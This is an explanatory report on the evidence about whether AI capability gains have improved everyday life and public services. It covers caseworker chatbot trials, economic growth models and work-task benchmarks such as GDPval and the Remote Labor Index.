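# Have AI Capability Gains Improved Everyday Life and Public Goods? The Evidence So Far

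## What would count as an improvement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks such as answering questions, writing software, reading medical scans or steering a car. They improved very quickly between 2023 and 2026. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, an OpenAI announcement of 8 September, described the company's GPT-6 Astra model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. On 31 July OpenAI had announced more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. It has since put weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, at 1.2 billion, although people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Gains in capability and use are not in themselves benefits, because a person may never use a better model, or may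 use one every week without saving time or money or getting a better result.

Capability means what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Benchmark scores are a weak guide to benefit. Models with similar scores can behave differently with users and lead to different results for them, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compared forecasts with results in software engineering, clinical note-taking and clinical decision support, and found that users, vendors and developers all expected more than they got. Part of the shortfall came from the time people spent checking the AI's work and fitting it into existing routines. A gain smaller than people expected can still be real,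 but confirming it takes evidence beyond test scores.

### From a capable model to a better life

Five things have to happen before a capability improves anyone's life:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Someone uses it for the task.
3. The task gets faster or better.
4. The service or product changes in price, quality or waiting time.
5. People's lives improve.

The chain can break at any point. For example, a firm might save labour and keep the money, and its customers would see no change. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends mapping a similar chain before any evaluation starts, from inputs through outputs and outcomes to long-term impacts, and writing down the assumptions behind each step. The guidance does not cover benchmark testing, on the ground that measuring impact needs a different approach and broader evidence.

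Claiming food benefits is one example. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its rules are complicated, and many families ask a caseworker at a nonprofit organisation whether they should apply and what income they must report. Nava, a company that builds software for government programs, made a chatbot for these caseworkers. It runs on a general-purpose language model and draws its answers from documents that Nava's staff vetted.

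One question is whether the model can do the task. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) assembled 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP and had expert auditors verify the answers. Nava's chatbot got 85% right on the questions used in their study. It got 76% on a subset of 89 that the researchers also asked without answer options, which is closer to how families ask questions.

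One test of improvement is whether people use the tool. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week, and use fell over time. Nava PBC collected reasons for the limited use: some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that the tool existed, some worried about passing on outdated rules, and the chatbot could not yet list nearby shelters or hotlines.

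One test of improvement is whether a task gets faster or better. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers a 45-question test and showed chatbot suggestions to 94 of them. The caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions about 70%. The median time per question was nearly the same, at 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. But when the suggestion was wrong on an easy question, caseworkers' accuracy fell by about two-thirds.

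The evidence does not show whether the service or families' lives improved. For the service to improve, offices would have to give real clients better advice or see them sooner, and Chen and colleagues' summary of the pilot gives no figures on either. For lives to improve, families would have to receive grocery money they would otherwise have missed. Gosciak and colleagues did not measure this. They consider the number of people who take up SNAP very far removed from a caseworker's answer, with many other influences in between. Take-up would be an awkward measure anyway, because the correct advice is sometimes that a family does not qualify.

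### Terms that are easy to confuse

The caseworkers' test scores are a process measure, meaning a result inside a service, such as minutes saved, better notes or fewer errors on file. An outcome is a result for the person the service is meant to help, such as recovery from an illness, learning, a shorter wait, a lower price or an injury avoided. Authors sometimes mix the two. Chen and colleagues list caseworkers' accuracy and the reading level of the chatbot's answers under the heading "Outcomes", though both are process measures. They also report a 40% gain in accuracy, which is relative to the starting score and equals 21 percentage points.

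Public services and public goods overlap only in part. A public service is one that government provides or funds, such as a school, a clinic or a benefit office. A public good, in the strict sense, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A weather warning is a public good, but a caseworker's time is not, because an hour spent with one family is unavailable to another. The difference affects how far a gain can spread. A better storm forecast can reach everyone at almost no extra cost, whereas better advice in a benefit office reaches people one appointment at a time.

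AI systems also come in two broad types. A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many kinds of task, while a specialised system does one job, such as reading mammograms or forecasting the weather. Capability leads to benefit differently for each type. A hospital that installs a mammogram reader decides where it goes and which scans pass through it, so buying the system more or less ensures that it gets used. Use of a general-purpose model depends on many separate decisions by people who may forget about it or trust it too much. Nava's chatbot, which uses a general-purpose model for a single job, falls between the two types, and in the pilot it had the adoption problems of a general-purpose tool.

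### What would have happened without the AI

An improvement that follows the arrival of an AI system may have other causes. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), from the Beeck Center at Georgetown University, describes a Wisconsin agency that used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need before they can work. The agency issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and people who started jobs sooner earned an estimated $54 million in extra wages. These figures concern people's waiting time and income, so they are more relevant than any test score. But the comparison with earlier years does not separate the effect of the AI from other possible causes, such as more applicants, extra staff or simpler rules.

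A randomized trial deals with this problem directly. Researchers randomly assign people, or whole groups such as clinics and classrooms, to have the AI or go without it. The two groups should then match on average in experience, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the AI.

The answer still depends on what the comparison group was doing. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or chatbots during the test, although caseworkers can normally consult both, along with policy manuals. The 21-point gain is therefore over unaided memory, and the gain over normal practice may well be smaller. For this reason, under the UK guidance, evaluators should describe "business as usual" precisely before the AI is introduced.

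Researchers often cannot randomize a system that is already in service, but they can compare its record with the rate for people or for the older method, called the comparison rate. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 25 in 10 million miles, or 2.5 per million. The fleet's rate is about 38% lower. People mostly argue about whether the human rate is a fair comparison. If the fleet avoids motorways and snow while the human figure includes both, the two rates describe different kinds of driving.

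Chance also affects results, and a confidence interval shows how much by giving the range of values compatible with the data. The usual version is the 95% interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. For the invented fleet, 25 crashes in 10 million miles give an interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.7 crashes per million miles, all of it below the human rate of 4. If the fleet had instead had 5 crashes in 2 million miles, the rate would still be 2.5, but the interval would run from about 0.8 to 5.8, so the fleet could be either much safer than human drivers or somewhat worse. An interval that includes "no difference" does not prove that there is none, and often means that the study was too small to tell. Chen and colleagues give this explanation for their inconclusive results on whether the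 chatbot eased the strain on caseworkers. Even a narrow interval does not make up for a bad comparison, because it accounts only for chance.

### Which result to measure

Process measures are popular because they are quick and cheap to collect, and improvements in some of them do lead to better outcomes. But they can also mislead. The Beeck Center gives the example of a system that catches more benefit fraud but also wrongly cuts off eligible people. Its fraud figures look excellent, while the people the program is meant to help are worse off. Counts of AI tools are even weaker evidence. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier, but these totals don't show whether anyone got a decision sooner.

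The right outcome to measure, and when to measure it, also depend on what the service is for. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns against mistaking what people can do with AI help for a lasting ability. A student may write a better essay with a chatbot, but only a later test without it can show whether the student has learned anything. This distinction hardly matters for a benefit claim, because the family needs a correct answer, whether or not the caseworker has memorised the rules.

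Some benefits may also go unrecorded. If a family asks a chatbot about its claim at home and never visits an office, the office has no record of it. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, point out that statistical agencies collect far less data on unpaid activity at home than on paid work, so official productivity can appear to fall when a new technology moves a task into the household. They compared Google's data on conversations with its Gemini model with a US survey of how people spend their time. Government forms and civic obligations took up a far larger share of the conversations than of people's time. The comparison shows where people turn to AI for help, but not how much time they saved or whether the answers were right.

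### Studies of yesterday's models

Research takes time, and general-purpose models change every few months. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested such models. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 15.6 months at publication. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help only a little, because the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when a journal received the manuscript, and the journal then took a median of 137 more days.

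In medicine, the most rigorous studies test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. They attribute the lag more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, and among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs.

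That argument is weaker than it looks. A trial that began with a current model may have ended up in the discontinued group because it took two years. The comparison among current families also rests on only 22 trials.

Readers can easily miss the lag. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave the date of the test. They add that a finding is not false just because the model tested was far from the best available. Similarly, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about the system tested, but that it is a mistake to read it as a statement about AI today.

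How much an old result understates the benefit of today's systems depends on what limited the benefit in the original study. If the limit was the model's mistakes, a better model should help, and the old trial will be too pessimistic. If the limit was how people used the model, the result may hold for much longer. Gosciak and colleagues designed their trial so that its findings would still apply as models improved. They wrote the suggestions in advance, rather than using one chatbot's live answers, and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers who saw suggestions that were 96% to 100% correct answered only about 76% of the questions correctly, because they did not always follow good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got about a third wrong.

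## What economic theory predicts

Many economists expect AI's benefits to be smaller and come later than the pace of model improvement suggests, largely because most work includes steps that even a perfect model would not remove. In Gosciak and colleagues' trial, for example, caseworkers had to decide whether to accept each suggestion.

### Steps that AI does not speed up

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors. The same arithmetic applies to any job made of successive steps:

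total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Here s is the share of the work that gets faster and g is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a building permit takes 100 days, 10 of them for drafting documents. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, s is 0.1, g is 10 and the speed-up is 1 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 1.1. Drafting shrinks to one day, and the applicant waits 91 days instead of 100. A model that drafted a hundred times faster would save 9.9 days, and no model could save more than 10 days by speeding up drafting alone. The applicant would gain far more if AI sped up more of the steps. If it made half of the process ten times faster, the wait would fall to 55 days.

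The example assumes that the other 90 days stay the same, but they could get shorter or longer. If applications mostly wait because officers are busy drafting other permits, faster drafting shortens the queue too. If applicants also use AI and send in more applications, the queue may grow.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, tasks cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output even if machines supply unlimited amounts of all the others. The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the effort on every other task held constant, their equation for output becomes Amdahl's formula.

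In their simulations, growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. These results are preliminary, and they rely on historical estimates that the researchers made by using ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic."

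Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. An optimist can accept the mathematics of weak links and still expect rapid growth if AI soon does nearly every task. Physical work is the main difficulty for that view, at least in the next few years.

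### Adding up the savings

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for small changes, the economy-wide gain from a cost saving is roughly the share of all costs affected multiplied by the saving on those costs. If drafting documents makes up 2% of all costs and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.6% more with the same resources. This is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with all the labour and capital used, rather than with hours worked alone.

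Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the rule to AI in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. In his calculation, AI could substantially speed up tasks that account for about 20% of gross domestic product (GDP), and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27% on average, and labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. If incomes rose in proportion, someone earning $60,000 would gain about $400 a year by the end of the decade.

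Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the inputs of both papers:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could speed up | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI would be profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
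| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The estimates differ most in the share of tasks, partly because they define it differently. The 60% comes from a study of which human abilities AI could match, whereas the 20% comes from a classification of tasks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) started from a later version of that classification and estimated that 42% of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities.

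The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and reflects prices at the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that prices would keep falling. The same study projected that the profitable share would reach about 50% after ten years if computing costs fell 22% a year, and about 80% if they fell 50% a year. To estimate labour savings, Aghion and Bunel also used an experiment on programmers that Acemoglu had set aside as too narrow. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's at the bottom.

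*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much larger estimate of about 20% over ten years, the product of 19.9% × 175.1% × 57%. The 175.1% is a projected productivity gain from better models. The estimate is too high for two reasons. It leaves out the profitability input, as if firms would use AI wherever it could help. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving, although no cost can fall by more than 100%. Producing 175% more per hour cuts the labour cost of a task by about 64%. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 7%, and also including Acemoglu's 23% for profitability lowers it to less than 2%.

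*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios. By 2030, GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, depending on whether the paper assumes modest, substantial or extreme change. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and assigns no value to AI's use in unpaid work at home.

Faster research could raise growth beyond the gains from cheaper tasks, an effect that Aghion and Bunel left out. Korinek and colleagues included it and found that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks still limit research. They think this is probably a lower bound.

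### How the inputs have changed since 2024

The 23% figure is the most out of date. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, explains that fixed costs kept it low. A custom vision system costs about the same to build whether it replaces one hour of work a day or a hundred shifts, so a bread factory might buy one but a corner bakery would not. Starting with a general-purpose model is far cheaper because a firm can pay by use.

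AI output still needs checking. Thompson reports that experienced workers graded it on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found the best models' work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. Finding the other third is part of a firm's cost of using AI.

Anthropic found that its Claude models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. After accounting for failures, the company lowered its estimate of AI's potential boost to annual US labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2, The Decoder reported.

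Adoption also lags behind what the models can do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers and found that they used generative AI in many occupations and tasks, though in most of those tasks fewer than half of workers used it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes most firms as using AI lightly or not at all.

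Acemoglu said in Fortune (2024) that rapid progress might take AI well past the 4.6% of tasks in the calculation (20% × 23%), but thought it unlikely. Models have since improved greatly, but in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of only about 0.55% over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitable to automate, and argued that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

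The 23% figure now looks too low, but raising it alone does not produce a boom. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, 50% gives a productivity gain of 1.4% over ten years, and 80% gives 2.3%. Larger gains require AI to do a much wider range of work or save far more on each task.

### Why measured gains may come late

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021 that a major new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers making 100 units a week, and assigns five of them for a year to redesign procedures and train colleagues. Output falls to 95 units for the same hours of work, so measured productivity drops 5%. The new procedures and training are valuable, but statisticians do not count them as investment the way they would count a new machine. When the new procedures later raise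 output to 110, the statistics show a sudden gain but not the investment that produced it.

Electricity is the standard example of a delay between a new technology and its productivity gains. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine lined up along one central rotating shaft. Gains came only decades after the dynamo appeared, once small motors let owners rearrange the floor. Hazan (2026), in *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?*, puts the lag at nearly forty years, and Aghion and Bunel put it at about thirty. Aghion and Bunel count from the 1990s, when machine learning gained prominence, so they expected AI's gains within a few years of 2024. Counting thirty years from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s, so the parallel is a poor guide to when they will arrive.

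The J-curve also makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret. Productivity would be flat if AI had little effect, but also if firms were still reorganising, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* points out. Economists also disagree about the recent pickup. Brynjolfsson sees it as the start of a "harvest phase", according to Fortune (2026), while Carollo and colleagues think its causes probably predate generative AI. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by tracking the firms that reorganised first, which should pull ahead of similar firms if the J-curve is right.

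### Who keeps the savings

Pass-through is the share of a firm's savings that reaches customers as lower prices or better quality, and it usually depends on competition. Rivals copy a new idea, and prices fall towards the cost of production. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 3% of the total value their innovations created for society. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, by Collis, summarises his finding as the other 97% going to consumers.

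The 3% is an average over many industries and decades, and may not apply to a market with a few large AI developers. Aghion and Bunel warn that a small number of companies dominate the supply of data and computing power. They argue that the digital giants first raised productivity growth and later slowed it by discouraging new rivals, and that in AI these companies are dominant from the start.

Savings also have to pass through two markets before they reach customers. If AI developers kept 20% of a saving and the firms that use their models kept 40% of the rest, customers would get 48%. Competition looks stronger among the firms that use the models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites evidence that AI lets smaller teams start businesses, which should push prices down even if few companies build the models.

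Collis estimates that consumers received about 93% of the gains from generative AI in the United States in 2024. The estimate compares what users said the tools were worth to them with developers' revenue. It describes an early market in which many people used free versions, and developers could raise prices later. It also leaves out business customers and any gains to those businesses' own customers.

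Owners of capital may take a larger share of income while the economy adjusts. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, productivity gains go entirely to wages in the long run, because investors can always build more machines. Before 2030, however, machines in the model are scarce enough to earn higher returns, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% in the extreme scenario. So Nordhaus's 3% is a reasonable long-run guess for competitive markets but a poor forecast of who gains this decade.

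### Public services and public goods

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, yet musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Services that depend on human time therefore grow more expensive relative to machine-made goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If wages rise 2% a year and a teacher still teaches the same number of lessons, each lesson costs about 49% more after 20 years, and a fixed budget buys about a third fewer lessons.

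AI could make this worse for some services. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside office, sales, management and professional work end up 34% higher than without AI. That would benefit home carers and bus drivers but raise costs for the councils that employ them. A richer economy could cover those costs, but only if governments collect and spend the extra money.

Cost disease lasts only while a service needs the same hours of human work. A chatbot that tutors pupils or explains benefit rules might reduce those hours. It might also improve the service without reducing them, as the suggestions did in the caseworkers' test.

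Two features of government slow adoption further. Agencies usually work to fixed annual budgets, so spending on retraining and new software competes with current services, and a finance ministry may take back whatever the agency later saves. Agencies also rarely have competitors, so a permit office that ignores a faster method does not lose applicants to another office. But public agencies have no shareholders to keep the savings, so a well-run office could use all of them to shorten waits.

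Private firms supply too few public goods because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Suppose a flood forecast costs $10 million a year to run and is worth $5 to each of five million people, or $25 million in all. If only one person in ten pays the $5, the forecast brings in $2.5 million, and no company will run it. If AI cut the cost to $2 million, that revenue would be enough to cover it. Cheaper production can therefore lead companies to supply some public goods, but many will still need a government or donor to pay.

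### Predictions to check

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the spread of forecasts to three testable questions: whether AI's uneven abilities are temporary, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. Together with the theories above, these suggest results to look for in the evidence:

1. Time saved on single tasks should exceed the improvement in the whole service. Waiting times that fell as fast as task times would count against the bottleneck argument.
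2. AI that completes a whole process with little human checking should help people sooner than AI that assists with one step.
3. Acemoglu's gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would be invisible in national statistics. A lasting acceleration of half a point or more, with no other good explanation, would favour the optimists.
4. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganise around AI should show growing gains after a dip. If the early adopters still show none after several years, the effect is probably small.
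5. Prices should fall, compared with other prices, where AI does much of the work and many firms compete. If costs fall and prices do not, sellers are keeping the difference.
6. Labour-intensive public services should show better process measures well before shorter waits or better outcomes, and public goods should improve most where someone other than the user pays.

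## Tests of AI models on realistic work

Every estimate in the previous section depends on how much paid work AI can do and how often the result is good enough to use. Economists could only guess at both in 2024. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure them with benchmarks that imitate paid work. These tests are closer to everyday usefulness than exam questions are, but they still measure capability, which is only the first of the five steps from a capable model to a better life.

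### GDPval: office tasks that experts wrote

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of office work, which covers 44 occupations. These come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers picked the occupations that pay the most in total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work is digital.

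Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a prospective client a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The model gets the price list but has to find the standards online. The tasks took experts seven hours on average.

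A different expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the finished products without knowing which one a person made. One comparison takes over an hour. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties, measured on 220 of the tasks. The blinding was imperfect; Grok, for instance, sometimes referred to itself by name. Pairs of human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the score partly reflects the graders' taste.

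Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would score 60%. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, so graders preferred the expert's product slightly more than half the time. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. They compared three benchmarks of paid work and found GDPval the closest to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to tell them apart. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, contain no GDPval score.

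A score of 74% does not mean that AI could do 74% of these jobs, because each request contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models did worse. The researchers also left out tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. Their estimates of time and money saved assume that a worker tries the model, checks the result, tries again if necessary, and does the task by hand if the model still fails. Under those assumptions the models could save both, but the researchers did not observe anyone working this way in a real office.

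### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from complete jobs that clients had already paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork supplied the material, and reviewers cut 550 projects to 240. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less.

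Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. When the index launched in 2025, the best AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) was Manus, which passed on six projects, or 2.5%. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failures and missing or unfinished pieces in 35.7%.

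The rate has since risen sharply, to 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Because there are only 240 projects, the 95% interval around Fable 5's rate runs from about 12% to 21%, but even the low end is well above the rate at launch.

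Better test conditions explain part of the rise. The first agents had one hour and $30 of computing per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150, compared with $50 for the others. But an earlier round of upgrades to the test conditions had done little, as Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after it. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the models. Stronger models have appeared since July, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents can do now.

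| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240 projects that clients paid for |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, July 2026 | not available | 15.8% |

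Both tests count a tie with the professional as a success, so different pass marks cannot explain the gap. Much of it comes from the type of product, because models are better at text than at images, sound and 3D shapes. In the early rounds, models also had to use free substitutes for professional programs such as Photoshop, which does not run on the test computers. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, attribute part of the disagreement to each team having put together its own tasks.

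In the July results, the Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. This is evidence against project length as another reason, though Brand and Burnham listed it as one. Agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

These results make it hard for economists to give one figure for the share of work that AI can do, because AI's success at writing a report and at making a short film can differ greatly in the same month. Newer models also fail many long tasks outside the creative trades. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result on 122 professional workflows in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and it passed 45.9% of them.

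Human graders are expensive, so researchers are tempted to use an AI judge instead. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it on older models until it matched the human verdicts. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. A judge has to open the project files and inspect them as a client would, a skill AI agents still lack. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress even though its absolute scores are wrong.

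### How little of the world of work the tests cover

The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database divides the country's work into 1,016 occupations and 2,087 detailed work activities, such as writing computer code or maintaining medical records. GDPval covers fewer than 5% of the occupations. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to cover far more, starting with what people ask chatbots to do.

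The researchers collected about 4.5 million conversations that users had agreed to make public. Software searched for the conversations most similar to each work activity, and language models then checked the matches and discarded poor or unrelated requests. The researchers checked a sample of 50 matches themselves and found that 91% were right. An activity needed at least 50 usable requests to get its own test, and only 143 activities, or 6.9%, had that many. Even a search costing about 300 times as much would have raised the share to 38.6% at most, so public chat records cannot support tests for most kinds of work.

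To fill the gap, Wan and colleagues had a language model play workers in every occupation and write requests they might make. The whole set cost under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, but the requests are less realistic. For occupations in both tests, the two ranked models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The ten models tested, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. A language model also graded the answers, so the scores may have the problem that the Center for AI Safety found with its own AI judge.

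The same team estimated how much time chatbots could save. They had a language model play a worker, break a task into steps and estimate the time saved on each. This method suggests that workers in 46.6% of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks. An older method, which compares each task with a list of AI abilities, puts the figure at 68.7%. The two methods differ on taking restaurant reservations, for example. The older method estimates that AI could save 80% to 100% of the time, while the step-by-step method estimates 25% at most, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's booking system can do little. Both methods rely on language models' judgments, not on measurements of workers.

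About 79% of the tasks on which workers were predicted to save a quarter of their time showed little or no use of Claude. Many tasks with small predicted savings involve physical work. For others, Wan and colleagues name privacy rules and proprietary software as the main obstacles, which a better model would not remove.

### Coding tests move towards the maintainer's standard

Programming has had realistic tests for longer than most fields, and the best-known one is already too easy to be very useful. In SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University published in 2024, a model must fix real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether each fix works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems that people checked for quality. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had solved 95% of them, according to Digital Applied (2026).

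OpenAI had already dropped the benchmark. In February 2026 the company said that SWE-bench Verified no longer showed how good the best models were, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could answer those from memory. Many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which can happen when, for example, a test looks for a function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model's score could therefore overstate or understate its ability.

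Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this wear with a simple formula for how well one question separates the best models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that all models get right or all get wrong doesn't distinguish between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much exposure models or their developers have already had to the question. A question loses half its value at z = 0.5 and all of it at z = 1. A fixed test therefore becomes less useful as models improve, even if nobody cheats.

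A programmer's job has also always involved more than passing automated tests. The maintainers of a software project decide which changes to merge into the official version. They want code that solves the problem, follows the project's conventions, reuses existing code and leaves unrelated parts alone, because they will have to look after it for years. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would merge the AI's change. Cognition introduced version 2.0 in *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

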